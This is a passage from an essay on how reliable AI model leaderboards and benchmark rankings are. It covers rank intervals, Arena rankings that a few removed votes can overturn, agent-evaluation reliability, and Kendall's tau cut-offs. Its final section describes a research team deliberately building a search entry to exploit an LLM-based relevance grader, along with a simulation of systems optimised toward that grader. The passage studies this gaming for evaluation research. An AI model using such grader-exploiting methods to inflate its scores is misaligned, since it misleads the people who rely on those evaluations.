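In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) give each model a range of plausible ranks. On each task, they compare every pair of models with a paired test, correct for the number of comparisons, and count each model's reliable wins and losses. If one of ten models is reliably better than a given model and six are reliably worse, its range is second to fourth.

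In simulations, intervals from a simple bootstrap contained the true rank 98% of the time without ties but only 66% with ties. Intervals from the paired tests contained it at least 98% of the time in both cases. However, the coverage guarantee applies only to a model chosen in advance, not to one the buyer picked because it came first.

These intervals help separate noise from real dependence on the task. If a model has narrow intervals on two tasks and they lie far apart, its rank really differs between the tasks. If the intervals are wide, its rank may be the same on both tasks, and we can't tell from the data. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini found both patterns among 15 language models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects. The models formed distinct groups in high school macroeconomics, but all 15 were statistically indistinguishable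 in abstract algebra. Neuhof and Benjamini conclude that the variation between subjects is too large to ignore when picking a top model.

They also compute a wider interval that predicts a model's rank on a new task of the same kind, by sorting the ends of the single-task intervals and cutting off the extremes. This wider interval can hide the distinction again. On TabArena, a benchmark of 51 tabular datasets, two leading models had the same predicted range. One had wide intervals on most datasets. The other had narrow intervals on some datasets, mainly those where the task is to predict a number, and wide intervals on others. The published ranges are also narrower than readers may assume, because the chosen settings guarantee only that a model's rank on a new task will fall inside the range at least 45% of the time.

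### Leaderboards that a few votes can change

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks models by users' votes instead of test items. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the fewest votes they could remove to change which model ranked first. They estimated how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removed the most influential ones and recomputed the ranking exactly. On 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, removing two was enough.

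In both votes, one version of GPT-4 lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. In a Bradley–Terry ranking, such an upset lowers a model's score more than a loss to an equal does, because its score implied an almost certain win. In The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, suggests that voters may sometimes mis-click or not pay attention.

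Removing the most damaging votes is very different from random noise. Suppose A leads B by 5,050 votes to 4,950:

- Removing 101 of A's votes puts B ahead.
- Removing 101 votes at random typically changes A's lead by about 10 votes, so it has practically no chance of putting B ahead.
- In a fresh sample of 10,000 votes, A's lead would vary by about 100, so B would come out ahead roughly 16% of the time.

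Targeted removals all push in the same direction, while random ones mostly cancel out. The third figure is the one that measures sampling noise.

The percentage of votes that must be removed to erase a lead is also a poor guide to noise. If model A leads a closely matched model B by z standard errors among n votes, removing a share of about z/√n erases the lead. With a million votes, a lead of two standard errors is fairly solid, but removing 0.2% of the votes erases it. With 57,477 votes, erasing a lead of two standard errors would take about 480 removals. The rule is rough for a leaderboard with many models, but needing only two removals still suggests that the top two were practically tied.

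The same caution applies to MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully written questions. Changing its top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. Huang and colleagues think the percentage may be this high because of the questions and the expert voters, but the small number of votes would raise it anyway. In basketball data with 109,892 games, removing 17 was enough to change the top team.

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, also tried adding and reversing votes. On the same number of Chatbot Arena votes, they needed five removals or three reversals to change first place. On a web-design leaderboard they needed 179 removals, while Huang and colleagues had needed 18. Neither method tries every combination of votes, so these counts are upper limits on the minimum number of changes needed, and they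 depend a lot on the details of the analysis.

Thirty random changes barely affected the order of the whole leaderboard, and 30 targeted reversals lowered Kendall's tau with the original order only to about 0.985. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also used a stricter test, which required the lower-ranked of two neighbours to overtake the other by enough that their confidence intervals no longer overlapped. This took 13 times as many changes on average.

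Vote removal is therefore most useful for finding suspicious votes to inspect. Rank intervals or a bootstrap of the votes are better for deciding whether a lead is real. Moondra, Chughtai and colleagues (2026) analysed about 89,000 Arena comparisons of 52 models in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*. Nearly two thirds of the decisive votes cancelled out, and the top 50 models were statistically indistinguishable. If the votes cancel because users want different things, more votes of the same kind won't identify a model that is best for everyone.

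### Noise that more tasks cannot remove

Every method so far treats only the choice of test items as random. A coding agent's score also depends on its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and turns its output into actions. If a scaffold's tools happen to suit one model, that model benefits on every task, and resampling tasks won't reveal the advantage.

Generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for tests of people, accounts for several sources of variation at once. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) applied it to 29,923 agent runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, covering 54 models, 13 scaffolds and 9 benchmarks. They fitted a statistical model in which the chance of solving a task depends on the model, the task, the scaffold, the benchmark and how these combine.

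Effects that are the same for every model, such as a task's general difficulty, don't change the ranking. Without them, six components remain. Squaring the published standard deviations gives their variances, in units of squared log-odds:

| Component | What it captures | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| V_M | lasting differences between models | 0.61 |
| V_MB | models doing unusually well or badly on one benchmark | 0.27 |
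| V_MS | the same with one scaffold | 0.13 |
| V_MBS | the same with one scaffold on one benchmark | 0.30 |
| V_MT | the same on one task | 0.77 |
| V_e | everything else, including variation between runs | 3.29 |

With b benchmarks, s scaffolds and t tasks per benchmark, the reliability of a ranking of models is

V_M / (V_M + V_MB/b + V_MS/s + V_MBS/(bs) + V_MT/(bt) + V_e/(bst)).

Each source of error shrinks only when the evaluation includes more of the thing that causes it. The number of tasks, t, divides only the last two terms. As t grows, those terms vanish and the others stay as they are. Putting the variances into the formula gives these results:

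| Benchmarks | Scaffolds | Tasks per benchmark | Runs per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 1 | 450 | 450 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 1 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.46 |
| 1 | 3 | 150 | 450 | 0.59 |
| 9 | 1 | 50 | 450 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 3 | 17 | 459 | 0.86 |

With one benchmark and one scaffold, going from 50 tasks to infinitely many raises reliability by less than 0.03. Spreading about 450 runs over nine benchmarks and three scaffolds nearly doubles reliability. Hardy and colleagues report a similar improvement, from 0.44 with one benchmark to 0.75 with nine, for the same total number of tasks.

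They also analysed each benchmark separately. Reliability ranged from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, to 0.84 on CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents reproduce the results of scientific papers. An unlimited number of tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.10 on any of the nine benchmarks.

These figures are for ranking the models themselves. If the buyer will use a fixed combination of model and scaffold, a good fit between the two is an advantage and no longer counts as error. Reliability for ranking such combinations was between 0.94 and 0.99. The software team should therefore test each model in the scaffold that its engineers will use. If they haven't chosen one, the team should test each model in at least two or three.

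The scaffold estimates are the least certain in the study because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, and most scaffolds appeared on just one benchmark. The standard deviation behind V_MS is 0.36, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.61, so the gains from adding scaffolds could be much smaller or larger than the table shows.

In a further test, Hardy and colleagues drew 30 tasks from each benchmark 500 times, and the model that led on the full data came first in 99% of the draws. This is less reassuring than it looks, because some benchmarks had as few as 33 tasks and the draws overlapped heavily with the full data. Every draw also included the same scaffolds, so the result doesn't show whether the model would still lead with new ones.

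Hardy and colleagues compared their estimates with four outside benchmarks to check whether they carry over. Rankings by the estimated lasting differences agreed with the benchmark rankings at a mean tau of 0.79, against 0.46 for rankings by average score. This is encouraging, but three of the four comparisons included only six or seven models, and the difference was not conclusive on any single benchmark.

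### The ceiling on agreement

Low reliability limits how well two rankings can agree. Suppose two benchmarks measure the same quality T, with scores X₁ = T + e₁ and X₂ = T + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are independent errors. If each benchmark has a reliability of 0.44, T accounts for 44% of the variance in each score. The scores share nothing else, so their correlation is just 0.44. With different reliabilities r₁ and r₂, the correlation would be √(r₁r₂).

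If the scores are normally distributed, a correlation c corresponds to a Kendall's tau of (2/π) × arcsin(c):

| Reliability of both benchmarks | Highest expected tau | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.14 |

With reliabilities of 0.44, more than a third of the pairs would come out in opposite orders on the two benchmarks even though the true order is the same. An analyst who expects a tau near 1 would wrongly conclude that the benchmarks measure different things.

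Hardy and colleagues also published the tau between each pair of the nine agent benchmarks, and the average is only 0.22, close to the ceiling of 0.29. But that ceiling already includes some real disagreement, because the reliability of 0.44 treats a model's special strength on one benchmark as error. Counting that strength as signal raises the reliability of a benchmark with 50 tasks and one scaffold to (0.61 + 0.27)/1.39, or 0.63, and the ceiling to about 0.43. So the effects of tasks and scaffolds alone would lower tau from 1 to about 0.43, and real differences between the benchmarks would lower it further, to 0.29. The remaining gap to 0.22 could be due to chance, or to the benchmarks having tested different sets of models.

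The ceiling is even lower for a typical shortlist, because reliability depends on how much the candidates differ. Suppose the lasting differences among a buyer's five candidates are half as large as those among the 54 models, and the errors stay the same. V_M falls from 0.61 to 0.15, and the reliability of a 50-task benchmark with one scaffold falls from 0.44 to 0.16. The highest expected tau between two such benchmarks is about 0.10, so four or five of the ten pairs would typically change order even if both benchmarks measured the same thing.

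## How much disagreement should count as a warning

If noise alone can reverse four or five pairs out of ten, a fixed limit on disagreement will raise false alarms on some shortlists and miss real problems on others. Researchers have nevertheless used fixed limits for decades. The best known, a Kendall's tau of 0.9, comes from search engine testing and is better justified than most later ones.

### Where the 0.9 cut-off comes from

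Researchers compare search systems by running them on the same queries and having people, called assessors, mark which documents are relevant. Assessors often disagree. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, Voorhees (2000) tested whether their disagreement changes the ranking of the systems. The data came from the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's slides on the experiment, three assessors independently judged documents for each of 48 queries. Voorhees ranked the systems using one combination of assessors, repeated this with other combinations, and compared the rankings.

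Urbano, Marrero and colleagues (2012) report in *Overview of EIREX 2010* that when either of two assessors called a document relevant, both did so only 30% to 49% of the time. Yet the system rankings changed little. Tau ranged from 0.841 to 0.996, and NIST's slide *Consistency* gives a mean of 0.938, at which about 3% of pairs change order. NIST's *Why Is Relative Effectiveness Stable?* offers two reasons. Each system's score is an average over many queries, and most queries have a core of documents that every assessor accepts as relevant and that systems tend to rank above the marginal ones.

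As *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) recounts, Voorhees argued that two ways of evaluating systems are equivalent if their rankings have a tau of at least 0.9, because rankings from different assessors generally agree only about that closely, which rules out any finer comparison. A tau above 0.9 therefore means that changing the metric alters the ranking no more than changing the assessor would. The threshold was meant for deciding whether two evaluation methods are interchangeable, so a tau of 0.85 is not by itself a warning to a buyer choosing a model.

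The level of human agreement also depends on the task and the metric. NIST's *Compute Correlation among Rankings* reports that, in a TREC evaluation of question-answering systems, rankings from a single judge had a mean tau of 0.956 with the official ranking, which combined three judges. *How to Evaluate your Question Answering System Every Day* describes an automatic grader that reached 0.920 on the same 41 systems. That is above the 0.9 threshold, but the grader reversed about 33 of the 820 pairs of systems, compared with about 18 for a single human judge.

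On other tasks, rankings based on different people's judgements agree less. Urbano and colleagues had students judge documents for 24 search systems and compared the rankings from different combinations of students. The mean tau was 0.926 for a score that uses the top 100 results, but 0.739 for one that depends only on the position of the first relevant document. *Relevance Assessments for Web Search Evaluation* (2022) compared eight sets of human judgements on 36 entries to a web search competition and found tau values as low as 0.733. *Evaluation by Highly Relevant Documents* (Voorhees, 2001) found that results varied widely between assessors when only the best page counted.

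So the method behind the number carries over to other fields, but the number itself may not. If two or three of the buyer's engineers can score the same outputs, the disagreement between their rankings is a good yardstick for that task, and it may be well above or below 0.9.

### The repetition with neural systems

Voorhees's systems mostly matched words, and the assessors had detailed descriptions of what each user wanted. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on a 2019 TREC collection that researchers still use to compare neural search systems. The collection has 43 short queries without descriptions and four grades of relevance. Eight academics supplied two new sets of judgements per query. Some queries were ambiguous. "Dog day afternoon meaning", for example, could refer to the phrase or the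 film.

Assessors agreed much less than in the original study, with an overlap of 0.15 compared with 0.36, but the ranking of systems was again fairly stable. Mean tau with the official ranking was 0.897 when the combinations included some of the original judgements, and 0.879 with the new ones alone. Parry and colleagues regard this as a successful reproduction, and their table lists 0.890 for Voorhees's study. Both new values are modestly lower than NIST's figure of 0.938, and mean that between 5% and 6% of pairs were reversed, up from about 3%.

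Both results fall below the 0.9 cut-off, even though they measure only how much human judgements differ. An automatic assessor with a tau of 0.88 on this collection would also fall below it, even though it did as well as a new human assessor.

The average also doesn't show which systems moved. Older word-matching systems mostly kept their places. Systems that used large language models, or learned from their output, had the least stable ranks, and these newer systems are the ones a buyer would be choosing among. Some runs based on GPT-4o fell significantly when they re-ordered the results of a simple word-matching search, but were steadier when they started from a neural search. RankZephyr, a smaller model trained to depend less on the order of the documents it receives, often rose.

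### Cut-offs for language-model benchmarks

Researchers who compare language-model benchmarks use lower limits. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) found no consistent standard, citing one study that required a Kendall's tau of 0.7 and another that required 0.8 for both tau and Pearson's correlation, which compares scores instead of ranks. Using the same number for both statistics makes little sense, because Pearson's correlation was about 0.2 higher than tau across the paper's pairs of benchmarks. By the paper's fitted line, a Pearson correlation of 0.8 corresponds to a tau of about 0.69.

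In *Benchmark²*, Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026) compute tau between a benchmark and each of the others in its domain, then take the average. They call an average above 0.7 high, 0.4 to 0.7 moderate and below 0.4 low, but give no reason for these limits. A tau of 0.7 means that 15% of pairs are reversed, and a tau of 0.4 means 30%, compared with 5% for a tau of 0.9.

The bands do little to separate the 15 benchmarks that *Benchmark²* tests on 11 models. Most of the average taus lie between 0.70 and 0.79, and none is low. The models have between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, so many pairs are easy to order, which raises every tau. The two benchmarks in the next table are more informative. *Benchmark²* also scores how well a benchmark spreads the models out, and how rarely a smaller model solves a question that a larger one from the same family fails.

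| Benchmark | Mean tau with peers | Agreement with model size | Overall quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 0.52, the lowest of 15 | 0.85 | 0.79, the highest |
| SIQA (social reasoning) | 0.73, "high" | 0.23, the lowest | 0.40, the lowest |

AIME agrees least with the other benchmarks but gets the best overall score, while a benchmark with "high" agreement gets the worst. Model size is an imperfect measure of ability, and AIME's low agreement may partly be noise from a short exam. Still, a buyer who rejected AIME as an alternative because its tau was below 0.7 would have rejected the test that *Benchmark²* rates highest.

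### BenchBench and the comparison with peers

Perlitz and colleagues give the most thorough explanation of why a single cut-off doesn't work. They analysed more than 40 benchmarks, with results up to January 2024, and released their method as a Python package called BenchBench. An unrelated package of the same name measures diversity and sensitivity. They found that agreement between two benchmarks depends on three things besides their quality.

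How much disagreement should count as a warning depends first on which established benchmark serves as the reference. AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges answers to instructions, had a tau of 0.82 with LMArena but only 0.57 with MT-bench, although both are supposed to measure similar abilities. LMArena had a tau of 0.87 with MT-bench and 0.36 with the Open LLM Leaderboard. A researcher could therefore validate or discredit a new benchmark by choosing the reference.

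Tau is erratic when only a few models are compared, with a standard deviation across random selections of models that approached 0.25. For LMArena and MT-bench, tau ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on the number of models.

Finally, tau is lower among models of similar quality. It was lower for groups of neighbours in the ranking than for random groups of the same size, and the gap grew as the groups shrank. Among the strongest models, mean tau was only around 0.3. Weak entries also raise tau in rankings of search systems. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* reports that tau between automatic and human judging fell from 0.89 to 0.84 without the weakest 15 of 75 systems.

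In that 2024 paper, about 8% of the remaining pairs are in opposite orders. Tau is hard to interpret for a buyer's shortlist because the list is short and its models are close in quality. With five candidates, one reversed pair gives a tau of 0.8, so a cut-off of 0.9 would reject every ranking that isn't identical.

Perlitz and colleagues recommend at least ten models chosen at random, separate results for groups of 5, 10 and 20 neighbours, and a reference that averages the models' win rates over all suitable benchmarks. Together with their advice on the choice of statistic, this cut the standard deviation of the results from 0.31 to 0.10. In place of a fixed cut-off, they propose comparing a benchmark with its peers:

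1. Compute the agreement of many other benchmarks with the same reference.
2. Take the mean and standard deviation of these values.
3. Compute z = (the benchmark's own agreement − the mean) / the standard deviation.
4. Count the benchmark as agreeing with the reference if z is above −1.

If the peers' taus have a standard deviation of 0.08, the limit is 0.62 when their mean is 0.70 and 0.32 when it is 0.40. Setting the limit relative to the peers adjusts for anything that affects all the benchmarks alike, such as a shortlist of very similar models.

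The same adjustment can make a bad practice seem normal. In Zhang and colleagues' study, preparing the models equally raised the mean tau between benchmarks from 0.52 to 0.76. With a standard deviation of 0.10, the peer rule would set the limit at 0.42 before equal preparation and 0.66 after it. A tau of 0.50 would pass as normal only because unequal preparation is so common.

Peer benchmarks can also agree because they share a scoring format, as Desai and colleagues found. If nearly all of them use multiple choice, a good test with written answers may look like the outlier. The rule also flags about one benchmark in six when the peers' values are roughly normally distributed, however good or bad the group is.

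*Benchmark²* acknowledges this circularity, and Perlitz and colleagues warn that high agreement doesn't mean two benchmarks measure the same quality. Voorhees's yardstick is better justified because each assessor's opinion about relevance is legitimate, whereas benchmarks aren't all equally valid. The peer rule is reasonable when the peers have different known weaknesses and enough test items, but otherwise it mainly measures how conventional a benchmark is.

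### Comparing the reversal rate with chance

The disagreement can also be compared with the disagreement between unrelated rankings. In *Quantifying Ranking Instability Across Evaluation Protocol Axes in Gene Regulatory Network Benchmarking*, Kendiukhov (2026) re-ranked six methods for working out which genes control which others, using data from three human tissues and varying four parts of the evaluation.

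| What changed | Reversed pairs | Reversal rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which possible gene links count | 22 of 135 | 16.3% | 11.0–23.4% |
| Tissue | 26 of 135 | 19.3% | 13.5–26.7% |
| Database of known links used as the answer key | 34 of 106 | 32.1% | 24.0–41.5% |
| How gene names are matched | 0 of 165 | 0.0% | 0.0–2.3% |

To see what chance would produce, Kendiukhov shuffled the scores among the methods 5,000 times and recomputed the first reversal rate each time (a permutation null). The shuffled data gave 50% on average, and 95% of the results lay between 38.5% and 61.5%. The observed 16.3% is far lower, so the rankings clearly share information.

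The permutation test is very easy to pass. It rules out only that the two rankings are unrelated, and a buyer needs a metric that does more than beat random shuffling. The noise baseline from the paired bootstrap marks the other end of the range, and most real results fall between the two. A result near the noise baseline is reassuring. If the result is close to the permutation null, a model's rank on one metric is almost no help in predicting its rank on the other.

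On a short list, even related rankings may be hard to distinguish from chance agreement. Five candidates have 120 possible orders, and 14 of them reverse at most two pairs from the original ranking, so an unrelated metric would give a tau of 0.6 or higher about 12% of the time. An unrelated metric would also keep the winner in first place one time in five, so that is the baseline for judging how often the winner stays first.

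Kendiukhov also tried to predict which pairs would reverse by flagging those whose initial difference was smaller than a limit learned from the other tissues. This caught 64% of the reversals, which is low for what Kendiukhov calls a high-recall screen. Of the flagged pairs, 24% reversed, compared with about 16% of all pairs. A narrow lead was therefore only a weak sign of a reversal, and a large lead isn't a good reason for a buyer to skip the re-ranking.

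### Why a winner should be expected to slip

Tau treats all candidates alike, but the winner was chosen for its high score on the original metric. Because of this selection effect, which also underlies Goodhart's law, some of its advantage should disappear under any other metric.

The size of this slip is easy to calculate if the scores are roughly normal. Rescale both metrics so that the candidates have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let ρ (rho) be the correlation between them. A candidate with proxy score p then has an expected alternative score of

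E[alternative | p] = ρ × p.

The highest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54. With ρ = 0.8, the winner's expected score on the alternative metric is 0.8 × 1.54 = 1.23. The highest alternative score among the ten candidates also averages 1.54, so the winner trails it by 0.31 standard deviations on average, even without any gaming. By numerical integration, the winner also ranks first on the alternative only about half the time.

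The formula from the previous section, tau = (2/π) arcsin(ρ), gives a tau of 0.59 for this case. It also translates the published cut-offs into expected slips for the winner among ten candidates:

| Kendall's tau | Reversal rate | Correlation ρ | Winner's expected distance from the best, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (search systems) | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
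| 0.7 ("high" in *Benchmark²*) | 0.15 | 0.89 | 0.17 |
| 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| 0.4 ("low" below this) | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.63 |

The top candidate's expected drop under a second metric grows with the number of candidates, because the highest of many scores is more extreme. If the two metrics have a correlation of 0.8, the expected drop is 0.45 standard deviations with 50 candidates, compared with 0.31 with 10.

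A fall therefore counts against a particular winner only if it is larger than expected from selection alone. The alternative score varies around its expected value with a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²), which is 0.6 for a correlation of 0.8. A winner with a proxy score of 1.54 has an expected alternative score of 1.23, and would fall below 1.23 − 1.64 × 0.6 = 0.25 only one time in twenty. Among ten candidates, a score of 0.25 usually ranks fourth or fifth, so a drop to second or third is ordinary, but a drop to eighth needs an explanation.

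The correlation is the least reliable part of this calculation. An estimate of 0.8 from ten candidates has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.34 to 0.95. The winner's own fall also lowers the estimate, which makes the fall look less unusual than it is. It's better to estimate the correlation from a larger set of similar models, such as last year's candidates, and leave the winner out. If the discrepancies between the metrics were very uneven, the scores would not be normally distributed as assumed, and larger falls could occur without gaming.

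If the alternative metric is closer to what the buyer needs, an expected loss of 0.31 standard deviations still matters, even though it gives no reason to doubt the winner. A useful rule has to account for both how surprising the fall is and how much the buyer loses.

### Measures suited to a choice

Tau can hide problems at the top of a ranking. In *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval*, Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson (2008) compared a ranking of search systems based on full relevance judgements with one based on judging only the top few documents from each system. Tau was 0.898 over all the systems, nearly at the usual cut-off, but only 0.156 among the best ten and 0.909 among the worst ten. Sanderson and Soboroff (2007), in *Problems with Kendall's Tau*, had also concluded that decisions based on tau thresholds were less reliable than researchers assumed.

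Yilmaz and colleagues proposed a measure called AP correlation, or tau-AP, which gives mistakes near the top more weight. Go down the new ranking from second place, and let C(i) be the number of candidates above place i that also rank above that candidate in the reference ranking. With N candidates,

tau-AP = 2/(N − 1) × Σ C(i)/(i − 1) − 1,

where the sum runs from i = 2 to N. In their example, the reference order of eight systems is 1 to 8. The orders 4 3 1 2 5 6 7 8 and 1 2 3 4 8 7 5 6 both have a tau of 0.64, but tau-AP is 0.24 for the first and 0.77 for the second.

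If mistakes are spread evenly over the list, tau-AP equals tau on average. A tau-AP well below tau therefore means the disagreement is concentrated near the top. Tau-AP can change if the two rankings swap roles, so the written plan should specify which one is the reference.

For someone choosing a single model, even tau-AP can mislead. In this example, the proxy metric ranks five models in the order A, B, C, D, E:

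| Order under the alternative | Tau | Tau-AP | Is A first? | A's score | Best score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B A C D E | 0.8 | 0.50 | no | 79 | 80 | 1 |
| B A C D E | 0.8 | 0.50 | no | 79 | 92 | 13 |
| A E D C B | −0.2 | 0.04 | yes | 80 | 80 | 0 |

Regret is the best score under the alternative metric minus the original winner's score under that metric, so it measures how much is lost by keeping the original winner. It is the only measure in the table that separates the first two rows, which look equally bad under winner retention. Both correlations are worst in the third row, although the buyer loses nothing there.

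Regret is in units that the buyer can compare with a cost, but it needs a noise baseline because the best observed score is partly luck. Suppose ten models are equally good and each score has a standard error of 2 points. The highest score will be about 3 points above the average, so a chosen model with an average score on the alternative metric will appear to have about 3 points of regret when its true regret is zero. Regret also matters only to the extent that the buyer cares about the alternative metric, so a loss of 13 points on a metric they don't care about is no reason to change the choice.

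Another approach is to count reversals less when the scores can't separate the models. Kutlu, Elsayed and colleagues (2018), in *When Rank Order Isn't Enough*, found that 22% to 37% of the pairs of systems in 11 TREC collections weren't significantly different. Their significance-aware tau averages a value over all pairs, with two adjustable penalties. With the settings they used to compare evaluation methods, the values are:

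| Order of the pair | Significant difference in | Value |
|---|---|---|
| same | both rankings or neither | 1 |
| same | only one ranking | 0 |
| reversed | neither ranking | 0.5 |
| reversed | only one ranking | −0.5 |
| reversed | both rankings | −1 |

Ordinary tau doesn't account for significance, so it can stay high when an evaluation keeps the systems in the same order but can no longer distinguish them statistically. *How Discriminative Are Your Qrels?* (2023) makes a similar point about schemes for choosing which documents to judge. Almost all of them exceeded a tau of 0.90 with 6% of the full set of judgements, but tau couldn't show whether they preserved the significant differences.

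Kutlu and colleagues also built a ranking with a tau of 0.9 in which about 13% of pairs had gained or lost a significant difference. Its significance-aware tau ranged from 0.74 to nearly 1 depending on the penalties, so a buyer who uses this version of tau needs to set the penalties in advance.

The measure can also make a lack of evidence look like good agreement when the data are poor. If no difference is significant in either ranking, two unrelated rankings would still average 0.75 with the settings in the table, because half the pairs count 1 and the other half 0.5. For a single choice, the paired range for the winner's lead over each rival is a more direct check.

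### A graded rule

The following rule combines these findings, but nobody has tested it as a whole. It replaces the single cut-off with three questions about each alternative: Is the regret larger than noise? Is it large enough to matter? Is the winner's fall larger than expected from selection?

The buyer first writes down d, the smallest regret that would justify acting. Suppose a team expects to use 2,000 patches a year, and each patch its engineers reject wastes $50 of their time. Raising the acceptance rate by one percentage point would mean 20 fewer rejected patches a year, which saves $1,000. If looking further into the choice would cost $5,000, d is 5 points when savings are counted over one year. For a team that uses 10,000 patches a year, one point saves $5,000, so d is 1 point.

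The analyst then computes a 95% range for the regret and compares it with d. If there is more than one rival, the range should account for selecting the best of them, as the method of multiple comparisons with the best does.

| Level | 95% range of the regret | Winner's fall |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | entirely below d | any size |
| Unresolved | includes d | any size |
| Caution | entirely above d | no larger than selection predicts |
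| Warning | entirely above d | larger than selection predicts |

"Caution" means that the choice depends on the metric, so the buyer has to decide which metric is closer to the intended use. "Warning" means that, in addition, the winner did unusually badly for a model with its proxy score. Both d and the treatment of an unresolved result depend on the stakes. An unresolved result can count as no warning if the buyer can easily switch models next month, but it should count as caution if a bad choice would be dangerous or hard to reverse.

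In the example of two models that each attempted 200 issues, B led A by 20 issues in code review (range 8 to 32), so a buyer who chose A has a regret of 10 points (range 4 to 16). The result is unresolved for the smaller team, whose d of 5 points falls within the regret range, but at least caution for the larger team, whose d of 1 point falls below it. Two models are too few to estimate the correlation between the tests and the review, so the larger team would need results from other models to know whether A's fall is unusual.

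Checking a long list of alternative metrics will probably produce at least one false alarm. If 20 independent metrics each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. A single warning among 20 is therefore weak evidence, unless it comes from the metric the buyer trusted most beforehand. The evidence is much stronger if the same rival beats the winner on several metrics with different sources of error.

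The values of d, the penalties and the source of the correlation all belong in the written list of alternatives.

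## Whether a changed ranking reveals a gamed proxy

A warning under the graded rule means that the winner lost more than noise and selection would explain. Gaming is one possible reason. Whether a re-ranking can point to it depends on how often gamed and honest winners fall, which gives four outcomes:

| | The winner stays first | The winner falls |
|---|---|---|
| The proxy was gamed | miss | detection |
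| The proxy was not gamed | correct all-clear | false alarm about gaming |

A false alarm about gaming can still be a good warning about the choice, because a winner whose score isn't inflated may be weak at something the buyer needs. A miss can be harmless, because a model with an inflated score is sometimes the best one anyway. Placing a real case in this table requires knowing how the developers made the winner and how it did in a gold evaluation, and only a few published cases include both.

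### A search system built to please the grader

The clearest case comes from *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment*, by Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz. In a 2024 TREC task, 75 search systems each returned 100 passages for each of 301 queries. All the systems were scored with UMBRELA, a tool that uses a language model to grade how relevant each passage is. People also judged the systems, but on only 27 queries. The two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.89, and the researchers who made the comparison concluded that UMBRELA could replace human assessors.

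Clarke's team designed one of the 75 entries, uwc1, to exploit automatic grading. They collected the top 20 documents from each of 15 ordinary searches and had GPT-4o grade them with a published prompt. GPT-4o then compared the best passages in pairs, and the team submitted them in the resulting order. The entry came 5th under UMBRELA and 28th under the human assessors.

In the four-outcome table, uwc1 is a detection, but it was not visible in the overall tau of 0.89. A system that moves 23 places reverses at least 23 of the 2,775 pairs, and 23 reversals lower tau by less than 0.02. The detection came from a gold evaluation by human assessors. Re-ranking with another language model as the grader might well have missed it. The team built uwc1 by imitating UMBRELA with a different prompt, and the entry still did well under UMBRELA, so its advantage carried over from one automatic grader to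 another.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated every team doing something similar. They sorted the passages in each system's results by UMBRELA's own grades and scored the systems again.

| Systems compared (best by human judgement) | Tau with human ranking, as submitted | Tau after sorting by UMBRELA's grades |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | – | 0.38 |
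| Top 5 | – | −0.40 |

The share of reversed pairs among the top 60 systems rose from 8% to 18%. Twelve systems now scored above 0.95 under UMBRELA but between 0.68 and 0.72 under the human assessments. Scores range from 0 to 1 and are higher when relevant passages are placed near the top.

The negative tau among the top five, which means that seven of the ten pairs were reversed, is the most striking number in the table but the weakest evidence. Two unrelated rankings of five systems would reverse seven or more pairs about 24% of the time, and 27 queries leave plenty of room for noise, as Clarke and Dietz acknowledge. There is also no tau for the top five before the sorting. For the top 15 and top 20, which have one, tau fell by only 0.07.

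Part of the larger drop in tau among the top 60 may have occurred because the systems are more alike once they all use the same final sorting step. Tau falls among similar candidates even when nobody games the metric. The inflated scores are better evidence of gaming, since they don't depend on the order of the systems.

The sorting also consistently raised scores based on human judgements, because a language model that grades relevance reasonably well is also good at ordering passages. A second entry from the same team, uwc2, used a language model to reorder the results of the standard baseline search. This moved the baseline from 9th to 4th under human assessors and from 7th to 3rd under UMBRELA. So optimising for a grader can raise real quality and inflate the score at the same time. Gaming, as defined here, is only the part of the score's rise that the improvement in quality doesn't explain.

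### Translation systems tuned to automatic metrics

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly competition that comes close to a field test of re-ranking. Its organisers publish several automatic scores for each system, and people then judge the leading ones. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, ranked the 2025 entries by the average of up to five rescaled scores:

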